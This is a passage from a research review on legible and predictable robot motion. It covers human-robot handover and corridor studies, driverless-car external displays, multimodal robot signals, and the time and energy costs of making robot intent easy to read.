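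Legible movement made no significant difference to how accurately people judged when to step in. But the study had only ten people in each of six groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

### How averages hide a lunge

Pagliarani and colleagues warn that one unexplained lunge may matter more than many ordinary trials. An average can hide such a lunge. Suppose robot A has a predictability score of −1.0 in each of 100 handovers. Robot B scores −0.9 in 99 of them, but in the other it lunges at the person and scores −8. Robot B's average is −0.97, so it ranks as more predictable than robot A.

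Researchers can avoid this by reporting the worst trials separately and describing what happened in them. They also need enough trials to catch rare events. If a robot lunges once in a thousand handovers, there is about a 90% chance that it won't lunge in a study of 100.

### What a sound test would contain

Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that hands cups of water to elderly hospital patients. Before testing it, researchers should write down who will be watching, what those people will know, and which goals they might think it has. Researchers should also choose their main measures in advance, because so many are available that one may favour the robot by chance.

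An observer test could come first. Viewers would watch videos of movements from several planners, including ordinary functional motion, filmed from the bed, the visitor's chair and the doorway. They would guess the robot's goal at fixed points in each video and rate their confidence, and they could answer "none of these". No viewer should have supplied data for the observer model.

The robot would then hand real cups to people while they do another task. Researchers would record when people reach for the cup and when they pull back, and ask for their impressions. Some trials should put the robot in unfamiliar conditions, such as a blocked camera, a delayed signal, or a person who hesitates. Pagliarani and colleagues want tests to cover the robot's fallback behaviour too, since stopping and recovering can confuse people as much as the task itself.

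Studies should test the same people several times, because predictability can change as people get used to a robot. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, watching 13 examples raised the share of people who recognised the robot HERB's real movement from 62% to 77%. Recognition did not improve for bottle positions at the edge of the range, which the examples had left out. With a less natural style of movement, recognition rose only from 34% to 48%, and showing people up to 29 examples did not raise it further. A single session can therefore underestimate how predictable a robot will become, while repeated sessions with the same few tasks can overestimate it. Researchers should also measure how close people stand, because some participants in these experiments moved within reach of the arm once they were used to it.

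Bystanders need a separate test, because a participant who has signed a consent form and heard an explanation of the robot is no longer really a bystander. Researchers would have to observe visitors who have had no introduction to the robot, and first record whether they looked at it at all.

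## Does legible movement help the people nearby?

Legible movement helps some people in some tasks. In some experiments, it let people start their share of a job sooner, push less on a joystick or walk more smoothly past a robot. Other experiments found no measurable benefit, and in one of them exaggerated reaches made people's guesses worse. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in what people had to do and what they did not yet know about the robot.

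### Working beside a robot arm

The 2013 experiments on legible movement used videos, so they could not show whether it helps anyone do a job. Dragan and colleagues tested this in 2015 by having 18 people from the local community make tea orders with the robot HERB. The participants were aged 18 to 61, and most had no technical background. After a practice round, each did the task once with each type of movement (functional, predictable and legible), in varying order.

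Each round had four orders. Participants knew that the robot would fetch the two front cups first and then the two back cups, so they had to work out its target only on the first and third orders. The target was harder to work out on the third order because the back cups stood close together, while the front cups stood far apart.

The researchers measured coordination time, which runs from the robot's first movement until the person names the right cup or reaches for the right ingredients. On the third order, it was 33% shorter with legible movement than with predictable movement, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. Coordination took much longer with functional movement than with either, but the researchers had picked a misleading example of functional movement.

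The early start did not clearly shorten the job. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible than with predictable movement, but the average difference in total time was not statistically significant. Videos of the sessions showed that some people identified the cup early and began gathering ingredients, but then lost time by pausing to look back at the robot and check their guess. The researchers had also given every reach the same duration, so the comparison left out any time a robot would lose by taking a longer path.

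Participants rated functional movement below the other two styles on every scale, including trust, comfort and how fluently they and the robot worked together. Legible movement tended to score higher than predictable movement, but the differences were not significant. When participants had to choose a favourite, 12 of the 18 picked the legible robot, although participants did not feel any safer with it.

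They also tended to rate the legible reach as more predictable. Some called it "natural" or "direct", and some complained, wrongly, that the straight reach had first headed for the wrong cup. The researchers then asked 16 people online, who had no tea to make, which reach matched their expectations, and they chose the straight one about 70% of the time. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who need to read a robot's intent come to believe that they expected whichever movement helped them. Questionnaires completed after a shared task may therefore fail to distinguish legibility from predictability.

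### Showing a user what the robot has understood

Someone steering an assistive arm with a joystick knows which object she wants, but not whether the robot has guessed it. If the arm's path would suit either of two objects, she can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick. *Legible Shared Autonomy* tested assistance that exaggerates the arm's movement towards the object the robot has inferred.

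In the first test, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring objects on a screen. When the program paused halfway, they had to say which object the robot predicted they wanted. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, little better than chance. With legible assistance, they were right in 96% of trials at a medium setting and 99% at a high one.

In the second test, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance cut the effort they put into the joystick by 27% and raised their average rating of the collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2 out of 10. Each reach took about 1.2 seconds longer, an increase of 12%.

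In the screen test, people found the high exaggeration setting more intuitive than the medium one (8.4 against 6.7 out of 10) but rated the collaboration about the same, and some thought the high setting was too assertive. The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. A clear movement should help the user notice the mistake, but this robot also takes more control as its confidence grows, so the user might have to push harder to correct it.

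### Passing a robot in a corridor

For their hallway trials, Goyal and colleagues built a corridor 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long in their laboratory. They asked 45 people to walk up and down it, putting coloured stickers on a pad at each end as if they were inspecting a factory. A wheeled robot always travelled the opposite way, so it met each person head-on.

Each participant did five rounds of about 80 seconds, with a different controller steering the robot each time. The five controllers were:

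- **No signal:** the robot made progress and avoided collisions.
- **Destination:** the robot made it clear which end of the corridor it was heading for, which amounts to driving straight there.
- **Fixed side:** the robot signalled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random.
- **Adaptive side:** the robot predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other.
- **Social Momentum:** the robot reinforced whichever way the two had begun to turn around each other.

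The table gives the average results. Competence and discomfort are ratings on nine-point scales. A longer conflict-resolution time means the two settled on a comfortable gap earlier.

| Controller | Competence | Discomfort | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
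| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People rated the adaptive-side and Social Momentum robots as significantly more competent than the other three. The robot that signalled its destination had the worst average on every measure in the table, although its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the robot that signalled nothing. Participants complained that it "ignored my location" and found it more frustrating and physically demanding than the two adaptive robots. They also changed speed more abruptly beside it than beside any robot that signalled a side. Everyone in the corridor already knew which end the robot was going to, so making this clearer did not help them.

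The fixed-side robot gives the best evidence of what a signal does by itself, because it did not adjust its choice of side to the person. People walked more smoothly beside it than beside the robot that gave no signal, and settled on a gap almost a second earlier. But they rated the two robots equally competent, and some said the fixed-side robot "didn't adapt to my walking style". A clear signal seems enough to make people walk more smoothly, but only robots that also took account of where people were going got higher ratings.

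Those higher ratings may reflect the robots' courtesy as much as their clarity. The adaptive robots did more of the avoiding, and participants praised the adaptive-side robot for "giving me space". Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate the effect of signalling a side from that of making way. They could largely rule out local custom as the explanation, because following it was not associated with better results. Pairs passed on the customary side in 69% of all encounters, with the highest share for the destination robot (81%) and the lowest for the fixed-side robot (51%).

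The controllers did not differ significantly on the most direct question, about how easily participants could tell where the robot wanted to go. The wording may partly explain this, since participants could know that the robot was going to the far end without knowing which side it would pass on. Even so, the only evidence that people understood which side the robot would take is how they walked.

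### Passing a robot while distracted

The second corridor study tested whether legible movement still helps people who are distracted. Another 45 people walked the same corridor while listening to a spoken passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. They met three of the robots: the one that did not signal, the adaptive-side robot and Social Momentum. The task did distract them, as they walked more slowly than people in the first study (0.96 metres a second against 1.11) and reported about twice the mental demand.

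Participants' ratings no longer differed between the robots, but they changed speed significantly less beside Social Momentum than beside the robot that did not signal. They also changed speed less on average beside the adaptive-side robot than beside the robot that did not signal, but that difference was not significant. Conflict-resolution times were 2.35 seconds for Social Momentum, 1.78 for the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 for the robot that did not signal. All three times were longer than in the first study, even for the robot that did not signal, so a longer time cannot simply mean that people understood the robot sooner.

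Goyal and colleagues found no sign that distraction changed how much legible movement helped people, though they had predicted it would help distracted people more than attentive ones. As a possible explanation, they suggest that distracted people respond to movement at the edge of their attention without consciously working out what it means.

Fast walkers may benefit more. Among distracted people, Social Momentum's advantage over no signal was about twice as large at a brisk walking pace as at a slow one. However, this came from an exploratory analysis, and the overall test for an effect of walking speed was not significant.

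Participants in the two studies had average ages of 22 and 24, and those in the first were recruited through university mailing lists. In both studies, people met one robot at a time, and it moved at no more than 0.33 metres a second, about a third of their own speed. A robot that slow gives people time to recover from a wrong guess and little reason to fear a collision. A faster robot would make an early signal more valuable but leave less time to notice it, and these studies can't show which effect would be larger. They also provide little evidence about older pedestrians or crowds.

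### Supervising a robot that makes mistakes

In a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, legible movement did not make people significantly better at judging when to step in and correct a robot that sorted coloured shapes. The study compared legible movement with predictable movement and with deliberately misleading movement, in which the arm set off towards a hole it was not going to use. The researchers had expected legible movement to help, because a supervisor could see early that the arm was heading for the wrong place and stop it.

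Legible movement did not get people to correct the robot sooner either. When the robot was usually right, people stepped in after an average of 13.6 seconds with legible movement and 13.5 seconds with predictable movement. When it was usually wrong, they waited longer, 14.8 and 14.3 seconds respectively.

The style of movement may have made so little difference because people corrected the arm late. With both legible and predictable movement, they let it cover at least 84% of its path, on average, before they corrected it. In the two-cup example, the curved reach has lost its advantage by three-fifths of the way, so a supervisor who waits until near the end gains nothing from it. Also, in half of its planned mistakes, the robot missed the holes and put the shape down close to the right one. Movement that shows which hole the arm is heading for probably gives little warning of a near miss.

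One result counted against legible movement. People who pushed harder on the arm generally placed the shape more precisely, but for the robot that was usually wrong, this link was weaker when it moved legibly than when it moved predictably. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that designers consider predictable movement for a robot that often fails, to encourage careful corrections. The evidence for this is thin because the link was weak in every group, the groups were small, and the analysis treated each person's many corrections as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

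### When a straight movement is just as clear

Other experiments raise doubts about exaggeration. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, with a row of 15 cups in between. The robot could reach ten of the cups. Each person watched 150 eight-second reaches and kept a pointer aimed at the cup they thought the robot was reaching for.

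People settled on the right cup soonest when the robot's hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup all the way. They were next fastest when the hand pointed at the cup but moved in an exaggerated curve. The difference was never statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that straight movement is better, but it does not support the curve either. The direction of the hand did matter, since people took significantly longer when it moved in a straight line but pointed down at the table.

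Zhao and colleagues suggest that the crowded table made the curve confusing. This fits Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which favours a direct path to the middle object in a row. Zhao and colleagues took the idea of exaggeration from that work but used a standard curve for every cup, so their result is stronger evidence against exaggerating every movement than against the formula.

A second experiment found that exaggeration can do harm. Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, began by studying how people make their own reaches clear. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles 5 centimetres apart. In one condition nobody was paying attention, and in the other the person had to show an observer, through movement alone, which bottle she wanted. With an observer, people took slightly longer (750 milliseconds instead of 650) and opened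 their hands earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for example by taking the bottle from the top instead of the side. Few visibly exaggerated their path.

The researchers then programmed a simulated arm with different combinations of these cues and showed 30 people 96 videos of it. Viewers stopped each video when they could tell which object the arm was reaching for. The score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower scores were better. A plain reach scored 0.53 and an exaggerated one 0.63. A slower reach with a changed grip scored 0.46, and all four cues together, including exaggeration, scored best at 0.44.

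Kebüde and colleagues point out that viewers saw the arm on a flat screen from a single angle, and that the arm exaggerated its movements only sideways. Nikolaidis and colleagues had already found that a movement planned without regard to where the viewer is can mislead them. Slow movements also score too well, because someone who needs one second to decide uses half of a two-second video but only 40% of a 2.5-second one. That flaw does not affect the comparison between the plain and exaggerated reaches, which differed only in their path.

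In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several methods of planning arm movements and found that their relative merits depended on the arm's design and on how the researchers measured success. Kebüde and colleagues summarise this work as showing that simple or straight movements can express intent as well as legible ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is.

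Clutter limits what any movement can convey. In *Through the Clutter* (2024), people watching a robot arm above an uncluttered table were fairly sure of its target with either of two legible planners. When the table was cluttered, they were still uncertain after the first part of the movement, although the researchers' own planner did significantly better than an established one. Dragan writes in her thesis that legible movement loses most of its advantage over predictable movement as scenes become more complex.

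*Legibot* tested a legible planner for a service robot that approaches people. The planner scored higher than an ordinary one in the online test, and the difference was statistically significant, but the researchers concluded that the robot's movement was still not highly legible.

### Who benefits, and in which tasks

Legible movement helps when a person lacks a fact that affects what she does next and the movement can supply it in time for her to use it. In the tea study, both conditions held for the two back cups but not for the two front cups. The front cups stood so far apart that the straight reach already showed which one was the robot's goal, so legible movement saved no time. Dragan and colleagues think functional movement may be enough for repetitive factory work in which people have separate, known roles and keep their distance. They recommend predictable movement for people who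 work close to a robot and already know its goal or can easily see it.

What a person needs to know about the robot depends on the task. The tea-maker needs to know which cup it will take, the joystick user needs to know what it has understood, and the pedestrian needs to know which side it will pass on. A home robot might meet the same person in all three situations within an hour, so it would have to change what it signals as well as how much it exaggerates its movements. The corridor results suggest that a robot that signals a fact the person doesn't need may do no better than one that signals nothing.

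People may also need less help as they get used to a robot. Dragan expects this in long working relationships, but she doesn't expect the need to disappear, because two goals can still lie in the same direction. People know well how other people move, and they still exaggerate their movements when they work together. Her tea study, with only four orders in a round, was too short to test how far the need would shrink, and the corridor studies gave each person about 80 seconds with each controller.

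## When should a robot use lights, sounds or words as well as movement?

A robot can show its intent through movement only while it is moving, and only for an action it has already begun. In the tea task, the curved reach shows which cup the arm is fetching now but not which one it will fetch next. A delivery robot standing at a kerb looks the same whether it is about to cross, waiting for a pedestrian to pass, or broken. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot may hesitate because it is being cautious, giving way, replanning or failing. Someone nearby needs to know the reason, because they can walk on if the robot is giving way but should keep clear if it has failed.

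Engineers can fill these gaps with an external display, which uses lights, symbols, text or sounds to show people outside a machine what it is doing or will do. For example, a stationary robotaxi gives a cyclist no sign that a passenger is about to open the door. By 2023, Waymo's cars could show cyclists a warning on a roof dome, according to *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026), a review of 620 publications on such displays.

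### What each channel can carry

Tran and colleagues found no agreement on the best channel, because each fails in some conditions. Bad weather and strong light weaken visual signals, and street noise drowns out sounds. The table lists the main differences.

| Channel | What it conveys best | How far it carries | Must people learn it? | Who may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture and gaze | Direction, giving way | Wherever people can see the body | A little, and it is easy to misread | Blind people |
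| Lights | Faults, whether the machine is working | Far in the dark, less far in sun or fog | Yes, except for conventions such as red for a fault | Blind people, some colour-blind people |
| Projected path | Where the machine will go next | The ground close by | A little | Blind people, anyone who can't see the ground |
| Sound without words | That a machine is near | Around corners, but not over loud noise | Usually | Deaf people |
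| Speech | Reasons, requests, future steps | Talking distance | No, if they know the language | Deaf people, speakers of other languages |
| Text | Reasons, requests, future steps | As far as people can read the letters | No, if they can read the language | Blind people, young children, readers of other languages |

No single kind of signal reaches everyone, so a machine that meets the public needs at least one visible signal and one audible one. Waymo, for instance, added a high-pitched melody that helps riders with low vision find their car. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study with deaf and hard-of-hearing people, 24 participants said they decided when to cross mainly from the car's signals, almost always the visual ones, while only three said they relied on its movement alone. Vibrating phones and watches could reach people who are both deaf and blind,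 but only if they carry the right device.

Researchers often explain a signal to participants before testing it. Pedestrians on a real street get no such explanation, so researchers can easily underestimate how much people have to learn. *eHMI for All* (2026), for example, tested a light strip on pedestrians, drivers and cyclists after telling them that it would blink when the vehicle was going to let them cross.

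### How well people understand a robot's signals

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to signal what it would do next: posture (for example, leaning into a turn or crouching to give way), lights, a written phrase and the same phrase spoken aloud. Each of the 210 people recruited online watched ten short clips from a set of 78, which showed Spot at a crossing, turning, passing someone or starting to move. Some clips combined signals and some had none. Participants chose what the robot would do next from six answers.

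With no signal, people were right about 14% of the time, no better than guessing. Posture raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%.

The test favoured words, though, because phrases such as "turning left" almost repeated one of the answers and participants only had to read or listen. The researchers also enlarged the display in the videos and did not optimise the robot's postures for legibility. They acknowledge that videos may make lights, text and speech look more effective than they would be in person.

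People were not always more confident when their guesses were more accurate. Those who saw only the robot's posture guessed far better than those who saw no signal, but were slightly less confident (4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). People were most confident (6.1) when they got matching signals on two channels, such as text and speech, but they guessed no more accurately than with one channel. A second channel could still help on a street, where someone might miss the first.

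Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026), in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, compared how well people understood a robot's signals on video and in person. They ran the same test online, with 97 usable responses, and with 139 visitors to a science museum in Munich. A wheeled robot signalled either with a strip of lights on its base or through NAO, a small humanoid that rode on top and could turn its head, gesture and speak. On average, people understood 65% of the messages online but 35% in the museum, and understanding fell more with the lights than with the humanoid. The museum visitors watched in groups of 5 to 30, so many saw the robot from a poor angle, and they had more to distract them.

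The table shows how many people understood three of the messages, with both settings combined.

| Message | Lights | Gaze, gesture and speech |
|---|---|---|
| The robot wants attention | 39% | 85% |
| The robot is about to turn | 33% | 77% |
| The robot has an error | 77% | 91% |

The humanoid's average across all messages was only 55%, which is hard to reconcile with these shares, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact levels. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights work as well as the humanoid for simple states such as errors. In their figures the humanoid still did better for these, but by much less than for the other messages. People already know that red means a fault. The turn signal, a moving yellow light based on car indicators, did badly away from a road.

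Even a red light conveys little detail. In another scene, a forklift blocked the robot's way, and the robot pulsed red much as it did for an error. Most people (77%) thought this meant an error, which the researchers counted as correct. But people could not tell from the light that the robot needed someone to move the forklift, whereas the humanoid asked for this in words.

A robot can also try movement first and speak only if that doesn't work. Bo, Bejarano and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Proactivity*, asked 30 people to carry an object to one of four places and hand it to a robot. In one version, the robot predicted where the person was going and, if another place was closer to the robot, steered partly towards that place as a hint. If the person kept going the other way, the robot could slow down and ask which place they preferred.

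In 54% of the trials analysed, people followed the robot's hint without it having to speak. In 30%, the robot gave way and went to the place the person had chosen, and in the other 16% it had to ask. Movement alone was therefore often enough, but it was slow. Trials with hints took 8.3 seconds longer on average than trials without them, although Bo and colleagues describe the method as more efficient. One participant thought at first that the robot "was moving to the wrong place". The researchers did not test a robot that asked from the start, so the experiment can't show whether that would have been quicker.

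### Does a driverless car need a display?

A driverless car has no driver to make eye contact with pedestrians or wave them across, so companies proposed many replacements for these signals. Jaguar Land Rover gave a concept car large virtual eyes, the engineering company Semcon designed a car that smiles, and Audi proposed a laser that would spell out "Stop!" to pedestrians.

Before driverless cars were common, researchers studied how people would react to them by hiding a human driver so that the car appeared empty, a method known as the "ghost driver". According to Tran and colleagues, people in early trials interpreted the car's slowing, stopping and edging forward much as they would with any other car. Moore and colleagues, cited in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), argue that removing the driver doesn't create a social gap that a display needs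 to fill. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* cites earlier observations that support this argument, in which Dey and Terken found that pedestrians and human drivers rarely or never signal to each other explicitly.

Staged studies can miss how people behave when they are at risk. One study concluded that a display and slow driving made people more willing to cross, but *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) criticises it because the pedestrian never crossed in front of the car.

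Recent experiments suggest that a display adds little when people can easily see a vehicle braking. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026) put people among driverless shuttles in virtual reality. On most measures, people behaved much the same with and without a display, but they took slightly more steps backwards when it was on. The shuttles slowed down clearly and at close range, so people could already see them giving way. Participants also saw the display repeatedly over 12 trials and may have stopped noticing it.

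Displays are more useful when movement is ambiguous. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) cites evidence that they help particularly when a vehicle is moving slowly or its intent is unclear. People can't tell from speed alone whether a car moving at walking pace is about to stop or pull away.

Displays also make people bolder around driverless cars, which is an improvement only if the car really stops. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) collected 153 responses to crossing scenarios with a fully driverless car. The number of respondents who chose to cross immediately rose from one without a display to 13 with one. The share who would wait for the car to stop before crossing in front of it fell from 41% to 30%.

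In the wider literature, virtual-reality studies tend to show clear benefits from displays, while trials with physical prototypes have more mixed results. Tran and colleagues could not pool the results statistically because researchers measured such different things. They recommend asking when a display helps and whom it helps, instead of whether cars need one. Displays may be more useful to children, older adults and disabled people than to experienced pedestrians, and more useful in a shared square than at a junction with traffic lights.

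Companies have dropped most of the ideas for how self-driving cars could signal to people. In China, Baidu and Pony.ai rely mainly on their cars' movement to communicate. Elsewhere, most signals in use are simple lights, symbols and sounds, partly because lighting rules limit what a car may show.

### When a signal misleads

A display can contradict a machine's movement, for example if a car shows that it will give way and its software then changes the plan. Cohen and colleagues included conflicts like this in their clips, such as text announcing a right turn while the robot's body twisted left. People were less confident than when the signals matched, but no less confident than with no signal, and they trusted the robot only slightly less. A contradiction may therefore not make people wary.

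With a car, this could be fatal, because its speed and distance determine whether it can stop, whatever the display shows. A cautious designer would switch on the signal only once the car had begun to brake, but pedestrians would then get less of the advance notice that some of them want. Some begin looking at the windscreen when the car is about 25 metres away, according to *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, and others have asked for information earlier.

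A message can also be right for one person and wrong for another. Suppose a car stops for a woman at the kerb and shows "Walk". A man on the opposite pavement can read it too, but he would have to cross a lane where another car is still moving. "Braking" is safer because it describes the car and is true for both people. Tran and colleagues found that reviews generally favour such descriptions over instructions, although pedestrians sometimes prefer to be told what to do. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) suggests projecting signals onto the road as another option where several people share the space.

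Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested both kinds of message in virtual reality. They asked 45 people aged 20 to 28 to cross two lanes of driverless cars travelling at 14.4 kilometres an hour. In one arrangement, the cars in the far lane had displays and gave way, while those in the near lane had no displays and did not give way. The researchers counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time both looking at the near cars and waiting to cross. By this measure, "Walk" on the far cars misled 53.3% of participants and "Braking" misled 11.1%. The measure is indirect because the researchers inferred what people believed from where they looked and how long they waited.

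Whether the instruction "Walk" misled more people than the description "Braking" depended on what the other cars displayed. In a scenario where the near cars gave way and the far cars did not, if the far cars had no display, "Walk" on the near cars misled 42.2% of people and "Braking" misled 15.6%. If the far cars showed "Driving", "Walk" misled 4.4% and "Braking" misled 28.9%. Designers therefore can't judge a message by testing it on one car alone.

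Waiting times also depended on which cars had displays. Without any displays, people waited 11.7 seconds on average before crossing. Displays on only the near cars cut this to 7.6 seconds with instructions and 8.9 with descriptions, but displays in both lanes raised it to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds. Participants rated instructions as more useful and satisfying than descriptions, although instructions had misled more than half of the people in the worst case. A company that chose its display by asking customers might therefore choose instructions despite this risk.

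### Should movement or signals come first?

Pagliarani and colleagues argue that a robot should communicate mainly through movement and use signals to clear up whatever is still ambiguous, not to make up for confusing movement. If neither resolves the ambiguity, the robot should give way or ask. Cohen and colleagues found that people understood text twice as often as posture, which seems to conflict with this advice, but their viewers were all looking at the robot and could read the text. A display fails when it is dirty, faces the wrong way or uses the wrong language, whereas people can see a robot's movement from most sides.

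Movement should come first when people need to know what a nearby machine is doing now, because they will watch the movement anyway and it could hurt them. Lights, sounds or words should come first when the machine is standing still, needs help or is about to do something its present movement can't show. Better path planning, for example, would not have let people in the museum know that they needed to move the forklift.

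Signals would also work better if robots shared them. Pagliarani and colleagues want robots to have a common set, as traffic does, so that people who have learned to understand one robot can understand the next. Tran and colleagues note that car indicators began as an optional addition to hand signals and only gradually acquired a standard colour and position. Until robots have similarly standard signals, a robot that works among strangers has to depend on movement, plain words and the few conventions people already know.

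## What does it cost a robot to be easy to anticipate?

A robot that shows its intent through movement usually has to travel further or turn sooner than its task requires. *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation* (Taylor, 2024) describes legible motion as the use of "intentional inefficiencies". These take extra time and energy, and a movement that helps one person may get in another's way. However, a person who understands the robot sooner may save more time than the robot loses.

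### Weighing legibility against the task

Designers usually combine the two aims in one formula, and the planner looks for the movement that makes the total as small as possible:

$$J(\xi) = C_{\text{task}}(\xi) + w\,C_{\text{leg}}(\xi)$$

Here $C_{\text{task}}$ is the cost of doing the job, such as path length, time or energy. $C_{\text{leg}}$ is higher when the movement is harder to read, and a simple choice is 1 minus the legibility score. The weight $w$ sets how much extra task cost the designer will accept for a given gain in legibility. Goyal and colleagues used a formula of this kind for their hallway robots. Mavrogiannis and colleagues use a similar sum to define social navigation in general, with a broader "social" cost in place of $C_{\text{leg}}$.

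The two-cup example shows what happens as the weight rises. Suppose the hand can move zero, one, two or three units sideways before going straight to cup B, and the task cost is the length of the path.

| Sideways move | Path length | Legibility score | Distance travelled when the observer is 75% sure | Weight at which the planner picks this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0.770 | 1.30 | Below about 12 |
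| 1 | 5.47 | 0.809 | 0.93 | About 12 to 29 |
| 2 | 6.12 | 0.832 | 0.93 | About 29 to 48 |
| 3 | 7.00 | 0.850 | 0.93 | Above about 48 |

Each extra unit sideways adds more length than the one before and improves the score less. The two longest swings don't make the observer 75% sure any sooner than the one-unit swing, because all three begin with the same sideways movement. If she needs to be 90% sure, the two-unit swing gets her there after 1.9 units of travel instead of 2.3, but the three-unit swing is no better than the two-unit one. A planner with a high weight can therefore use a lot of the robot's time improving the score without helping the person.

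At a constant speed, the one-unit swing takes 9% longer than the direct reach. If the robot has to arrive at the same time as it would with the direct reach, it must move 9% faster, which raises the arm's kinetic energy by about 20%. For the three-unit swing, the kinetic energy nearly doubles.

At still higher weights the planner produces paths so wide that they confuse people, which is why Dragan and Srinivasa capped the cost of the movement. Once the path reaches the cap, the planner in effect maximises legibility minus the cost times a weight set by the cap. Without a cap, the path also depends on how long the planner runs. In Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, the paths grew more and more extreme as the optimisation went from 80 rounds to 1,000.

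### When legible movement costs nothing extra

The conflict disappears when an efficient movement towards the robot's goal would be inefficient for any other goal. Suppose the two cups stand on opposite sides of the hand, each five units away. After one unit of direct travel, the true cup is four units away and the other is six, so the observer's belief in the true cup is 0.88, compared with 0.69 when the cups stood side by side. No detour could raise that belief further, because a hand that moves one unit can get at most one unit closer to one cup and one unit further from the other. Yammanuru and colleagues also found that the straight path is the most legible one when the possible goals lie in opposite directions.

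The same is true of a corridor if the observer wants to know which end the robot is heading for, but not if she needs to know which side it will pass on, as people did in the hallway trials. So whether a robot can be legible without losing efficiency depends on what the person needs to know, as well as on the layout of the room.

### The robot's time and the team's time

A team can finish sooner with a slower robot. Suppose the hand in the two-cup example moves one unit a second, and the tea-maker starts work as soon as she is 75% sure which cup it is reaching for. Her share of the order takes six seconds, and the order is complete when she and the robot have both finished.

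With the direct reach, she starts after 1.30 seconds and finishes after 7.30. With the one-unit swing, she starts after 0.93 seconds and finishes after 6.93. The robot reaches its cup 0.47 seconds later with the swing but still finishes before she does, so the order is ready 0.37 seconds sooner.

If her share takes only three seconds, she finishes before the robot with either movement, and the order waits for the robot. The swing then delays the order by 0.47 seconds.

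The answer also depends on how the designer weighs the robot's time against the person's. If both count equally, the swing wastes slightly more time than it saves, even in the first case. It is worthwhile if her time is worth at least 1.3 times the robot's, or if two people are waiting for the same information and each saves 0.37 seconds.

The experiments with robot arms don't show how often a team finishes sooner when its robot moves more slowly. In the tea study, every reach took the same amount of time. In the joystick study, the reach was the whole task, so a slower reach meant the team took longer to finish.

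When a robot and a pedestrian meet, the pedestrian has to do whatever avoiding the robot doesn't. In *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions*, Geldenbott and Leung (2024) simulated nearly head-on meetings with several planners. One very cautious planner, which modeled the person as walking at a constant speed in a straight line, stopped the robot almost at once. A stationary robot is easy to predict, but the simulated person had to swerve around it. Another planner turned too late and too slowly, which also left the person to do most of the avoiding.

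Geldenbott and Leung's own planner adds a compounding 5% to the penalty on each action for every tenth of a second the robot delays it. A turn at the end of the 2.5-second plan therefore carries about 3.4 times the penalty of the same turn made now, so the robot turns early and shows which side it will take. In simulations, the robot and the person shared the work of avoiding each other more evenly and stayed at least a metre apart. However, the planner had the simulated person's destination, which it often would not have on a real pavement.

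### Costs to other people

A swing that helps the tea-maker could bring the arm towards a colleague working to the right of cup B. The legibility score doesn't measure this, so the designer has to add a separate penalty for coming close to people.

Jain, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization*, built a planner for a robot arm that does this. It adds up five weighted penalties, for coming close to the person, moving out of her view, being hard to read, leaving the default path and moving jerkily. Some of these conflict. For example, the first pushes the arm away from her, while the second draws it back to where she is looking.

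In one simulated task, the person and the arm reached for distant objects at the same time. The combined planner kept the arm more than 20 centimetres from the person for 95% of the movement, compared with 75% on the default path. It also raised the legibility score from 39.7 to 58.9. But the arm strayed from its default path nearly three times as much, measured by squared distance, as it did with a planner built for legibility. When the two reached for objects close together, the planner built for legibility kept the 20-centimetre gap for only 48% of the movement, compared with 52% on the default path. Jain and colleagues tested only five human movements in each scenario, so that last difference may be due to chance. They also measured deviation from the default path instead of time or energy, so it is hard to say how much more of either the extra legibility would require in a factory.

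A movement that helps one observer anticipate a robot can also mislead another. In *On Legible and Predictable Robot Navigation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Bastarache, Nielsen and Smith (2023) simulated a robot that could drive straight between two others without hitting either. With some planners, the robot swerved anyway to show one of them more clearly which side it would pass on, which made this less clear to the other.

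Yammanuru and colleagues found a similar problem with an observer who sees only part of the room. The path that was most legible to someone with a full view mostly avoided the area this observer could see, and scored 0.33 for her, compared with 0.44 for the straight path. A detour planned for her field of view scored 0.45, so it was hardly worth making.

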